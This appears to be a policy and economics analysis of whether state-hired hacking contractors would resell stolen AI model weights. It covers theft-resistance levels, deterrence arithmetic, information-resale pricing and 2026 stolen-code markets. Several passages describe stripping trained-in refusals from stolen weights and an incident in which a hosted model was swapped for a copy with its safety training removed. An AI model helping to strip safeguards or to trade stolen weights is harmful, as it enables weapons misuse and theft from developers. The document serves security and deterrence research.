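# Would a hacking contractor keep and resell stolen AI model weights?

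## What the contractor holds and what it can do with it

Some governments hire private companies and freelance hackers to break into computers. These contractors could steal an AI model's weights, a large file of numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Because the file can be copied, a contractor that steals it for a government can hand it over and still keep a copy. Whether the contractor would gain by selling that copy to someone else depends on what a buyer would pay, what the government would do to a contractor it caught, and how likely it is to catch the right one.

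### Model weights

A large language model converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with billions of stored values to predict the next piece of text. These values are the weights, which are among the model's parameters. The developer sets them by training the model, which means running it on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting the values to improve its predictions. The weights then contain what the model has learned. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time.

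*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrated on weights because so much of a developer's spending goes into producing them. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model is much cheaper, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words) by RAND's estimate. At half a cent, a thief would have to produce about 15.6 trillion tokens before the running costs equalled GPT-4's training bill. The figure would be lower if the thief's hardware couldn't run the model so cheaply. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the layout of the calculation, but RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal it.

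The stolen weights do not include the methods used to train the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, distinguishes between stealing weights, which gives the thief a working model at once, and stealing training methods, which helps with every later model but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use them. Banerjee, in the undated blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, also doubts that weights alone would teach a rival laboratory much. So the contractor has a finished product that a buyer can use without research staff, but it is a single version of one model, which newer models will overtake.

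How big is the file? The arithmetic is short:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes (16 bits), so a model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, shrinks the file but reduces the model's quality somewhat. The same model takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter and half a terabyte at half a byte, plus a little overhead.

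RAND expected these file sizes to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. That seems right for a developer monitoring the data that leaves its own network. Size does much less to help the government that ordered the theft keep the contractor from saving a copy, because the file is already on the contractor's machines and two terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive.

### Why the safeguards do not survive theft

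Developers protect a model against misuse in two places. On their servers, software screens requests and answers, and staff can cut off customers who abuse the service. A thief who runs the stolen weights elsewhere avoids these protections. The other protections are in the weights themselves, which are the numbers that hold everything the model has learned. Developers adjust these numbers to train the model to refuse requests such as one for help with a biological weapon, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again to undo that training.

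Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, said in an interview that the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama model had already shown that trained-in refusals do not hold, and that "almost nothing" stops someone with the weights from abusing the model (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

The practice has since become ordinary among users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a large site for sharing such models, hosted more than 6,500 labeled as having had their safety training removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. An incident that November gives some idea of how much the removal affects a model's capability. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, reported that an intruder at Prime Intellect,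 a company that runs open models for customers, had replaced a DeepSeek model with a modified copy. The copy refused almost nothing on safety tests, and its scores on two capability tests did not change.

A thief would have the same access to a stolen model's weights as people who modify open models have to theirs, so the result would probably be similar. But this rests on only two tests, and DeepSeek's published model may differ from a stolen frontier model.

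Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can protect a model even after its weights are stolen. The model may never learn the material, in which case removing its refusals would not help a thief get it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as a useful method for open-weight models, but warns of filtering errors and difficulties at large scale. A model built this way would be a poor purchase for someone who wants help with a weapon, but just as useful to someone who wants inexpensive help with programming.

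### Contractors, patrons and RAND's attacker categories

A hacking contractor is a private firm or freelancer paid to break into computers for a state. Its patron is the state agency that commissions the work, pays for it or protects the people who do it. The agency gets skills without keeping them on the government payroll, and some distance from the operation if it comes to light. The contractor gets an income and, while it stays useful, may get protection from the police at home. But the contractor may have other customers and may work on its own computers, and the patron sees only part of what it does.

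The usual terms for describing a hacking contractor's capability come from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and sorted hacking operations into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

| Category | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
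| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; also insiders, who have fewer resources but far better access | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, for a year, with state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
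| OC5 | 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The definitions do not mention contractors, so placing them takes some inference. RAND's scale rates operations, not organisations. A small firm working with its own people and money looks like OC3, but it could take part in an OC4 operation if its patron supplied legal cover and a stock of zero-day exploits, which are break-in tools that use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires researchers with any footprint in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hacking organisations. A Chinese state patron would therefore have many flaws to share with a contractor.

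The patron presumably lends its resources and legal cover only for the theft. A contractor that sells a copy without its patron's knowledge has only OC3 resources and no legal cover, and the agency it most needs to deceive may operate at OC4 or OC5. To the patron, the contractor looks rather like the insider in RAND's OC3 category, with modest means and excellent access.

RAND matched each category with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand operations of that strength. Several later publications build on this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the scale to protecting research secrets. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, wrote a first version of a standard for the highest level, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings and hardware for running models at that level. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026),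 in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders and experts about what to do first. The top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. This work focuses mainly on preventing theft, and RAND's 2024 report explicitly excluded planning for the aftermath.

What happens after a theft matters to the scale itself, though, because developers use the scale to decide how much security a model needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's reasoning about models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer argues that the people who would gain most from such help have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of OC3. This is plausible as a claim about who can steal the weights, but it leaves out who can buy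 them. If contractors resell, a group that could never have stolen the weights needs only money and a seller, and the developer's security level no longer reflects the people it was worried about.

### The four options

Once the file is on its machines, the contractor has four courses open to it:

1. Deliver the only copy to the patron and keep nothing.
2. Deliver a copy and secretly keep another.
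3. Deliver a copy and sell another to someone else.
4. Sell a copy and deliver nothing to the patron.

The patron presumably wants the contractor's only copy of the weights, but it cannot tell from the delivered file whether the contractor kept another, because copying a file does not change it. The patron could search the contractor's offices or require the contractor to work on government computers. Otherwise, it has to rely on the contractor's word.

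A contractor that sells the weights without delivering them to its patron gives up its fee and has to explain why the job produced nothing. That is awkward if the patron lent the tools and watched the operation, and more awkward if the developer later announces the theft. Selling without delivering makes more sense if the patron never ordered the theft and does not know about it, for instance when a contractor finds weights while inside a network for another purpose.

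Keeping the weights and selling them are separate decisions. Keeping a copy costs the price of a drive, involves nobody else, and can be reversed by deleting the file. The contractor may keep one for reasons unrelated to a sale. It might want the model for its own hacking work, with the refusals removed, or want something to hold in case the patron does not pay. It might also just neglect to wipe a backup.

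Selling the weights requires a buyer, who then knows what the contractor did and can use the file, pass it on or talk about it. The contractor can't undo that later. It might therefore keep a copy almost by default but never sell it, because the model could become outdated before anyone offers enough to justify the risk. So proof that contractors keep stolen material would not prove that they sell it. A patron that punishes sales harshly could also deter selling without affecting whether contractors keep copies.

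A contractor would probably sell the weights privately to buyers with their own hardware, rather than run a public service with paying subscribers. Banerjee argues that even a state like Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price, because it lacks the hardware and the economies of scale, and a contractor is worse placed than a state. Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay $100 million or more for the file, but doubts the figure, partly because the stolen model adds little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who cannot use a stolen training method might sell it to a better-resourced actor. A contractor with a two-terabyte file and nothing to run it on has much the same reason to look for a buyer.

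### No known case

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any state contractor has stolen or sold the weights of a frontier model. In the best-known cases of weights getting out, Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model by the French company Mistral in 2024, people who already had access leaked the files, and nobody seems to have paid for them.

The closest thing on record is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and it copies some of the model's abilities but not its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies accused six China-based AI firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US congressional committee for an industry body, Meserole (2026) warned that distillation carries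 over a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The accusations suggest that demand for frontier capabilities is strong, but also that some of the most likely buyers have another way to get part of them, which should lower the price they would pay a thief.

The lack of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A secret resale would be even harder to detect, because the developer, the contractor and the buyer might all prefer to say nothing, and the patron might not know about it.

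So the evidence has to be indirect, and different kinds bear on different parts of the contractor's calculation. Economic theory can show how the parts fit together and what happens to a price when the seller can always make another copy. Markets in stolen code, exploits and access to other people's networks can help estimate the price itself, though these goods differ from weights in important ways. Hardware calculations show which buyers could run the model.

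As for the danger, court records show whether people in this trade sell behind their patrons' backs, though they cover only those who were caught. The punishments governments have given hackers working for them suggest what a contractor could lose. Past leaks of weights show how quickly copies multiply once one is loose, which affects both the seller's chance of a second sale and the patron's chance of noticing the first. The patron must also work out whose copy leaked before it can punish anyone, so experiments on tracing leaked models are relevant too.

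## Economic theory of the decision to sell

### A single sale

In the usual economic account, people break the law when they expect it to pay better than anything else they could do with the same time and money. Becker made this argument in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the reprint of a paper from 1968, and wrote an offender's expected utility as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the crime, f is the punishment converted into money, and U measures how much a given sum is worth to the offender.

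For a contractor with a copy of a stolen model, Y is the sale price, S. The chance of conviction becomes q, the chance that the patron both notices the sale and blames the right person. Suppose that a contractor the patron catches has to give up the proceeds and also suffers a further loss, L, so that f = S + L. Suppose too that the contractor is neutral about risk, meaning that a 10% chance of losing $1 million bothers it exactly as much as losing $100,000 for certain. The formula then reduces to

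expected gain = (1 − q)S − qL

The sale pays when (1 − q)S is greater than qL, which is the same as saying

q < S / (S + L)

The table sets L at $10 million. Nobody has published a price for stolen frontier weights or a penalty for reselling them, so the figures are illustrative.

| Sale price (S) | The sale pays if q is below: caught seller forfeits the proceeds | The sale pays if q is below: caught seller keeps the proceeds |
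|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| $1 million | 9% | 10% |
| $20 million | 67% | Always pays |

A contractor that sells for $25,000 would lose on average unless the patron catches fewer than one seller in 400. At $20 million, it could gain on average even if it is more likely than not to be caught. The last column shows the effect of putting the money out of the patron's reach. Doing so makes little difference for small sales, but once the price exceeds L, a seller whose money is safe gains even if the patron is certain to catch it.

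The lowest price worth accepting under the same rule is qL / (1 − q). With L still at $10 million, that is about $530,000 if q is 5%, $2.5 million if q is 20% and $10 million if q is 50%.

q is the chance that the patron notices the model has got out, multiplied by the chance that it then blames the right contractor. If those chances are 50% and 20%, q is only 10%. Doubling either chance doubles q, but q stays low even for a patron that is good at spotting leaks if it can't tell whose copy leaked. L includes any punishment by the patron and the future work the contractor loses. Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding up the earnings lost and the value the prisoner puts on freedom, so the same sentence costs more for someone who would earn more outside prison.

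A patron weakens its own threat if it punishes suspects on thin evidence, because it may punish a contractor for someone else's leak. Contractors are deterred by how much selling raises their chance of punishment. Suppose a contractor that makes a $1 million sale has a 15% chance of being punished. If it would be perfectly safe if it didn't sell, selling is a bad bet, with $850,000 of expected proceeds against $1.5 million of expected loss. But if it would have a 10% chance of punishment anyway, selling adds only $500,000 to the expected loss, so the sale is worth making.

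### Selling again, and what it does to the price

After one sale the contractor still has the file, so why stop there?

One reason is that the risks add up. If the patron has an independent 5% chance of tracing each sale, its chance of tracing at least one of five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But the proceeds add up too. At $1 million per sale, with L at $10 million and all proceeds forfeited if the contractor is caught, the expected gain is $450,000 from one sale and about $1.6 million from five. Each further sale adds slightly less than the one before, because it also puts the earlier proceeds at risk, but the added gain doesn't reach zero until the tenth sale.

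This changes completely if the price falls. Suppose the second buyer pays only half as much. The contractor then has a 95% chance of gaining $500,000 and a 5% chance of losing $11 million, which works out at an expected loss of $75,000. It should stop after one sale. (The risks may not be independent in practice. One careless buyer could expose the whole series, while a file that is already circulating widely gives the patron more people to suspect.)

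There are good theoretical reasons to expect the price to fall. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, asked what a sole supplier could charge for a good that never wears out. The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) explains the reasoning. Once the supplier has sold to the customers who will pay a high price, it can make more money by selling to others at a lower one. Customers expect this, so they put off buying. If the supplier can change its price quickly, nobody has to wait long, so even at the start it can't charge much more than the cost of producing one more unit, which is close to zero for a file.

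For example, one buyer might value a model's weights at $20 million today, while a group of poorer buyers would pay $1 million each. The rich buyer expects the price to drop to $1 million within a month. If the model loses 10% of its value by then, the buyer can wait and get a model worth $18 million for $1 million, a gain of $17 million, so it won't pay more than $3 million now. If the model loses half its value, the buyer gains only $9 million by waiting and will pay up to $11 million now. A seller can therefore charge a larger share of a model's current value when the model ages quickly than when it stays useful for years.

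Coase suggested several ways for a supplier to avoid the problem, but most are impractical for a contractor. Leasing the good would mean running the model as a service, which takes hardware and exposes the seller for much longer. A money-back guarantee would also discourage the supplier from cutting its price, but a buyer of stolen goods can't take the seller to court over a refund. Coase also suggested making the good less durable, which happens without any effort by the contractor because newer models make old ones obsolete. Karp (1995), in *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture*, showed that a supplier of goods that depreciate can sometimes keep making a monopoly profit, although the outcome Coase predicted remains possible. I would not rely heavily on this result for model weights, because they do not wear out as a machine does, and a buyer whose model is outdated wants a newer model,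 not a replacement copy.

Coase's supplier charges everyone the same price at any given moment, but a contractor selling in private could quote each buyer a different price. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) finds that this freedom doesn't help the seller much, because buyers can copy and resell the information too. In the paper's model, one seller meets several buyers at random times, and each pair bargains over the price. Once one buyer has the information, that buyer can compete with the original seller to supply the rest. When trading opportunities come often, the price falls towards zero, and the original seller earns a substantial sum from at most one buyer.

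Their simplest case has two buyers who each value the information at 1 and split the gains evenly with the seller. If buyers can't resell, the seller gets ½ from each. If they can resell and everyone trades at the first opportunity, the seller gets almost nothing from either, since each buyer would rather wait and buy second. The seller can still get ½ from one of them by refusing to deal with the other until the first has bought. With five buyers who each value a model at $1 million, the seller would get $2.5 million without resale, or $500,000 with resale and this strategy.

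How fast does the price collapse in a market where meetings are rare? For the two-buyer case, Ali and colleagues' formula for the price that the last buyer pays simplifies to

price = r / (2r + λ)

where λ is how often a buyer meets a given seller and r is how quickly the players discount the future. A model that loses value quickly has the same effect as a high r. If λ and r are equal, the last buyer still pays a third of what the model is worth. If meetings are ten times as frequent, it pays a twelfth. Buyers and sellers of stolen weights would presumably find each other slowly, so the second sale might bring in less than the first without being worthless.

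The price of later sales depends more on how many people are willing to sell the model than on how many have the file. The patron government already has a copy when the contractor makes its first sale on the side, but if it wanted the model for its own use, it is unlikely to undercut the contractor. The same may be true of a buyer who values the model because its rivals don't have it. Ali and colleagues leave this motive out of their economic model, but mention earlier work by Muto in which it discourages buyers from reselling. Selling first to a foreign intelligence agency might therefore pose less risk to the price of later sales than selling first to a criminal group.

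Ali and colleagues also describe a way for the seller to escape the trap. It sells worthless tokens to every buyer but one, and releases the information to the remaining buyer only when all the tokens have been sold. Buyers pay for tokens to avoid being the one who pays full price for the information, which will be nearly free once that buyer has it. The seller earns as much as if resale were impossible. Buyers have to know who has prepaid, and Ali and colleagues suggest public announcements as one way to tell them. A contractor hiding from its patron can hardly announce prepayments to a whole group of buyers, and the buyers would also have to believe that it had the model.

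### Proving the goods are real

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, identified a paradox in selling information. Buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost". Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, illustrate this with an American agent in the Soviet Union who wants to sell a list of other agents' names. The KGB won't pay for names it can't check, and once it has heard them it has no reason to pay.

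Arrow noted that a buyer in this position may estimate the information's value from what similar information has been worth in the past. No sales of stolen frontier weights are on record, and swindlers can offer fake ones at almost no cost, so a cautious buyer would start from a low estimate.

Unlike someone selling a list of names, a seller of model weights can show the buyer what the model can do without handing over the file, by running the model and letting the buyer question it. This is fairly good evidence of the model's quality but weaker evidence that the seller has the weights, because anyone with an ordinary account could pass the buyer's questions to the developer's own service and send back the answers. Answers that the public service would refuse to give are better evidence, though someone who had found a way around the refusals could produce those too. A demonstration also requires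 hardware that the contractor may not have, and a buyer who asks enough questions can use the answers for distillation, gaining some of the model's abilities without paying.

The exchange itself is also risky, because a buyer who pays first may receive a useless file and a seller who delivers first may not get paid. Ali and colleagues discuss two earlier proposals for handling this problem. In Hörner and Skrzypacz's proposal, the seller releases information gradually and collects payment along the way. In Anton and Yao's, the seller commits to supplying the buyer's competitors if the buyer takes the idea without paying. A contractor could make that threat believably because weights are easy to copy, but carrying it out would mean another sale and another chance of getting caught.

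All this reduces what a sale is worth. If the contractor thinks there is a 60% chance that the buyer will actually pay an agreed $1 million, it should enter S as $600,000, and the break-even q drops from 9% to 5.7%. Demonstrations to people who never buy are worse still, since they bring in nothing and any of those people might report the contractor or be working for the patron. At a 1% risk each, five such demonstrations add nearly 5 percentage points of risk before the contractor has sold anything.

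Two technical ideas might let a buyer examine weights more thoroughly than a demonstration allows. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that buyer and seller each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The agents inspect the information and agree on a price, and the buyer learns nothing if the deal falls through. Schlegel and Sun analyse a related idea, in which someone can prove that they have forgotten what they saw, but they acknowledge that researchers have found ways to extract data from trusted execution environments.

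Neither a sealed environment nor querying the model can establish exclusivity. A sealed environment can prove that it deleted its own copy of a file, but the contractor had the file beforehand and may have kept another copy elsewhere. A buyer who wants to be the only customer has to take the contractor's word, as the patron did, and knows that the contractor broke its word to the patron.

### Future income as a deterrent

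A patron that can't watch its contractor closely can still give it something to lose. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) considers how a government can discourage its officials from taking bribes. The government can pay them more than they would earn elsewhere, so that they lose income if dismissed, and recover some of the expense by charging them a fee to enter the job.

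Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, applied similar reasoning to workers who can slack off without always getting caught. In their model, what a worker loses on dismissal is

yearly advantage of the job / (r + b)

where r is the interest rate and b is the yearly rate at which jobs end for unrelated reasons. Suppose a contractor earns $1 million a year more from its patron than it could elsewhere, and the interest rate is 5%. If the relationship would otherwise last 20 years on average (b = 5%), losing it costs $10 million, and a $1 million resale pays only if q is below 9%. If the relationship would last little more than two years (b = 45%), losing it costs $2 million and the same resale pays at any q below 33%. A worker who is about to leave anyway, in Shapiro and Stiglitz's words, "might as well cheat on the firm".

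They also found that dismissal does not deter anyone who can immediately find an equally good job. A hacker whom several governments want to hire has less to fear from being dropped by one of them, unless that government can also imprison the hacker.

By the break-even rule, the patron can deter a sale only if L, the amount the seller stands to lose, is at least S(1 − q)/q. With a 10% chance of catching the seller, deterring a $1 million sale requires an L of $9 million, which a long contract might plausibly provide. Deterring a $20 million sale requires $180 million. Good pay can discourage a contractor from selling cheaply to criminals, but it would take an extraordinary contract to outweigh an offer from one very rich buyer.

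This section has so far treated the contractor as a single decision-maker, but any employee with access to the file could copy it, and may have reason to sell it even when the owner doesn't. The owner of a hacking firm stands to lose the business and years of government contracts, while a junior employee stands to lose a salary and, depending on the punishment, some years of freedom. If the owner's L is $10 million and the employee's is $500,000, a $25,000 sale is worthwhile for the owner only if q is below 0.25%, but for the employee if q is below 4.8%. For a $1 million sale, the thresholds are 9% and 67%. The employee also doesn't have to share the money.

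Delayed pay is one remedy, but it does little to deter new workers. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, compare it to a trust fund that workers forfeit if they are caught cheating. The fund is large enough to deter cheating late in a career, but a new employee has almost nothing in it. They conclude that employers should watch new workers most closely and monitor them less as the fund grows. The problem is worse with stolen weights, because a copy is worth most on the day of the theft. A recent recruit, or a new firm on its first job for the patron, could have its most valuable opportunity to cheat when it has the least to lose. The patron could respond by spreading the fee for the theft over the period in which the model is still worth buying. This works only if the contractor trusts the patron to pay, and Akerlof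 and Katz assume an honest employer.

The evidence on whether higher pay reduces cheating is mixed, and it comes from public employees rather than hackers. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, studied what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies during a crackdown in 1996–97. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months and later settled about 10% below their original level. Higher wages made no difference while auditing was most intense, but were associated with less corruption at intermediate levels of auditing. This fits the theory, which predicts that people who are almost certain to be caught will behave honestly whatever their salary.

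Evidence from Ghana fits the theory less well. The government doubled police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribe-taking on the roads. According to IGC's *Can raising salaries reduce police corruption in Ghana?*, the police then put more effort into collecting bribes and took in more money. If officers ran almost no risk of dismissal, the theory would explain why the raise didn't reduce bribe-taking, but not why bribe-taking increased. Roadside bribes are small and frequent, whereas a contractor might be tempted to sell a model only once, so neither study is much help in estimating how strongly pay would affect the decision to sell weights. They do suggest that a patron can't rely on generous pay if it has no real prospect of catching contractors who sell.

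### Keeping a copy as an option

A contractor that keeps a copy of the weights holds what finance calls an option, the right but not the obligation to sell later if a good offer comes. Keeping the copy costs no more than a storage drive unless the patron sometimes searches its contractors. If being discovered would cost the contractor $10 million, a 1% chance of discovery adds an expected cost of $100,000.

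The option also expires before the model becomes worthless. Suppose a model would sell for $5 million on the day of the theft and its price halves every six months, with q at 10% and L at $10 million. The lowest price worth accepting is about $1.1 million, and the model's price falls below that after 13 months. Someone might still pay $600,000 for it at 18 months, but the contractor would be wrong to accept. The halving time is invented for the example. The real decline could be faster, given Banerjee's point that free open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind.

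An offer of $2.5 million at six months would bring an expected gain of $1.25 million, so an 8% chance of receiving that one offer would be enough to justify the $100,000 risk of keeping the file. A contractor that knows of no likely buyers may reasonably delete it, but one with regular customers for other stolen goods probably wouldn't.

The option becomes more valuable if L might fall. Suppose the patron stops giving the contractor work, and L drops from $10 million to $2 million. The lowest acceptable price then falls to about $220,000, and the period in which a sale makes sense in the example above grows from 13 months to 27. A contractor that would never sell while the relationship lasts could still keep a copy in case it ends. Dropping a contractor is therefore dangerous for the patron, particularly soon after a successful theft.

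### Risk, overconfidence and motives other than money

The figures so far assume a contractor that is neutral about risk. A contractor that dislikes large risks, as most people do, will be harder to tempt. Suppose it has $12 million, including the value of its future work, and would lose $10 million of that if caught. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in which each doubling of wealth adds the same utility, a $1 million sale is worthwhile only if q is below 4.3%, less than half the risk-neutral figure of 9%.

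Criminals may not be cautious, though. Becker showed that, for people who like risk, raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its severity by the same percentage, and that the opposite holds for people who dislike risk. He cites two studies of American felonies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, which usually found that the chance of punishment had the larger effect. This suggests that the offenders liked risk. If hacking contractors do too, a patron would do better to improve its tracing than to make its penalties harsher. But the studies covered crimes such as robbery and burglary in the 1960s, and the owner of an established company may feel differently about risk.

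The rule also uses the contractor's belief about q, which could be badly wrong. People who break into networks for a living, and usually get away with it, might well overrate their ability to hide from their own government. With S at $1 million and L at $10 million, a contractor that puts q at 2% expects to gain $780,000 by selling. If the true figure is 15%, its expected loss is $650,000. So contractors may sell even when selling is a mistake, and a patron with excellent but secret detection methods may deter few sellers even if it punishes many. A contractor that has seen its patron's surveillance at work may make the opposite error and assume that it covers everything.

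Becker's Y includes "psychic" income as well as money, which leaves room for grievance, ideology and the pleasure of showing off. These can be worth something even to a contractor that gets caught, because the patron can confiscate money but can't take back revenge. If G is the money value of that satisfaction, the contractor gains from letting the weights go when

(1 − q)S + G > qL

A contractor that leaks the model for nothing has an S of zero. With q at 5% and L at $10 million, it would do so if the satisfaction, G, were worth more than $500,000 to it. G can also be negative, for a contractor that believes in its government's cause and would be ashamed to betray it. Such a contractor might turn down a sale that otherwise looks profitable. A patron that pays late or breaks its promises gives the contractor a grievance and leaves it with less future income to lose.

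## Market prices for stolen code, access and data

There is no known sale of frontier weights, so an estimate of the sale price, S, has to start from the prices of other stolen goods. The closest are technology companies' source code, access to their servers, hacking tools and the contents of email accounts. Sellers often advertise their asking prices, but what buyers paid is rarely known.

### Asking prices

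In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP offered internal files from Mistral, the French AI company, for $25,000 on a hacking forum. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes about 450 repositories (project folders of code), totaling roughly 5 gigabytes. Some had names that suggested software for fine-tuning and running models, and others seemed to hold a website, a dashboard and a proposal for the drug company Pfizer. The group promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought within a week. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the price was negotiable and that the group invited Mistral to buy. Mistral confirmed that the hackers had got into a code management system, but said they had not reached its core repositories or research environments.

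That is about $56 per repository. This price is weak evidence of what a model would sell for, because the seller advertised code, and 5 gigabytes can hold at most 2.5 billion parameters at two bytes each.

Days later the same group was selling about 3,800 internal repositories stolen from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code. GitHub confirmed the theft, and the security company Sophos put the asking price at more than $50,000. The price rose to $95,000 after TeamPCP moved the sale from a forum to a site run by Lapsus$, another criminal group, according to CPO Magazine's *GitHub Hacker Claims Security Breach Involved About 4,000 Internal Repositories*. TeamPCP again threatened to release everything for free if nobody met its price. It may have raised the price because bidders had appeared, or only because it hoped for richer customers on the new site. The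 higher price still came to about $25 per repository, less than half of what the group wanted for each of Mistral's.

Hackers also put data from Mercor up for auction in 2026. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, so its files might reveal something about how its customers train their models. The company confirmed a breach that spring, and the hackers claimed to have 4 terabytes, Hackread reported on April 3. No price or buyer seems to be public.

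Access to a company's computers is cheaper to steal than its files, and criminals trade it routinely. PT Security's *Sale of access to an AI-project* (2026) describes a seller who wanted $10,000 for a login to the servers of an unnamed AI service, supposedly with 10 million users and all their conversations. Nobody has verified the offer. TeamPCP itself bought access. According to Krebs's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026), it offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever carried out the largest attack with a piece of its malicious code, and said it would pay "way more" for anything good that the contestants found.

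### What buyers have paid

Nobody has publicly confirmed a sale of the Mistral files. On September 17, a new advertisement titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum, and Mistral denied a breach (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The code on offer closely resembled the May material, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026). Anyone who paid for an exclusive copy in May probably had exclusivity for no more than four months. If nobody did, the September seller may have been charging for files that were already circulating.

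The GitHub sale has no known buyer either. TeamPCP's total income suggests that neither sale went well. The group broke into more than a thousand organisations but made only tens of thousands of dollars from extortion, according to a Google analyst cited in Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). That estimate might not include a private sale. But at full price, the two sales would have brought in up to $120,000, more than all the group's extortion.

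A criminal charge in Australia points the other way. Police there arrested two alleged TeamPCP members in August, and one of them is charged with dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The figures could still be compatible, because that threshold is presumably in Australian dollars, which are worth considerably less than American ones, and the money may have come from other crimes.

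TeamPCP let other groups use its stolen data in return for a percentage of any ransom. One of them, ShinyHunters, collected ransoms, paid TeamPCP nothing and then publicly broke with it. Meanwhile, an analyst from Google's security subsidiary Mandiant had been inside TeamPCP since March, with access to the server where it kept stolen passwords and keys. Google warned the companies that had issued these credentials so they could cancel them.

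A developer can't cancel stolen weights the way it can cancel stolen logins, so the weights will probably hold their price better. But keeping copies of stolen data helped investigators identify at least one of the Australian suspects. He had stored backups online in an account linked to an email address he used on a hacking forum.

The best-known attempt to auction something stolen from a state did even worse. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It published some of them as a free sample. These were real, and included a working attack on Cisco firewalls that Cisco hadn't known about. The group offered the rest, in an encrypted file, to the highest bidder, and losing bidders would not get their money back. If bids reached a million bitcoins, then worth more than $500 million, the group would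 release more files to everyone.

By October it had received less than two bitcoins, or a little over $1,000. It called off the auction, asked the public to raise 10,000 bitcoins instead, and then tried selling the tools one at a time. In April 2017 it published the password to the auctioned file for free. That month it also released another batch, which included EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that the WannaCry malware used in May to spread around the world.

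A seller with valuable goods and good proof earned almost nothing. The terms of the auction explain much of this, because bidders risked losing their money without getting the file, and a serious buyer would have drawn close attention from the NSA. Many observers also suspected that the group was a front for Russian intelligence and never cared much about the money. The auction is stronger evidence that public sales work badly than that nobody would pay for such tools. The Russian exploit broker Operation Zero, for example, has privately paid a single employee of an American defence contractor more than $1 million for exploits.

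Governments also pay for ordinary hacking work. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. The indictment alleged that i-Soon billed China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. At those prices, a contractor that delivered 20 inboxes a year would take in between $200,000 and $1.5 million. TeamPCP's asking price for 450 repositories was no more than a Chinese ministry might pay for one inbox. A contractor with steady government work would gain very little by selling to criminals at that price, and it would risk a lot.

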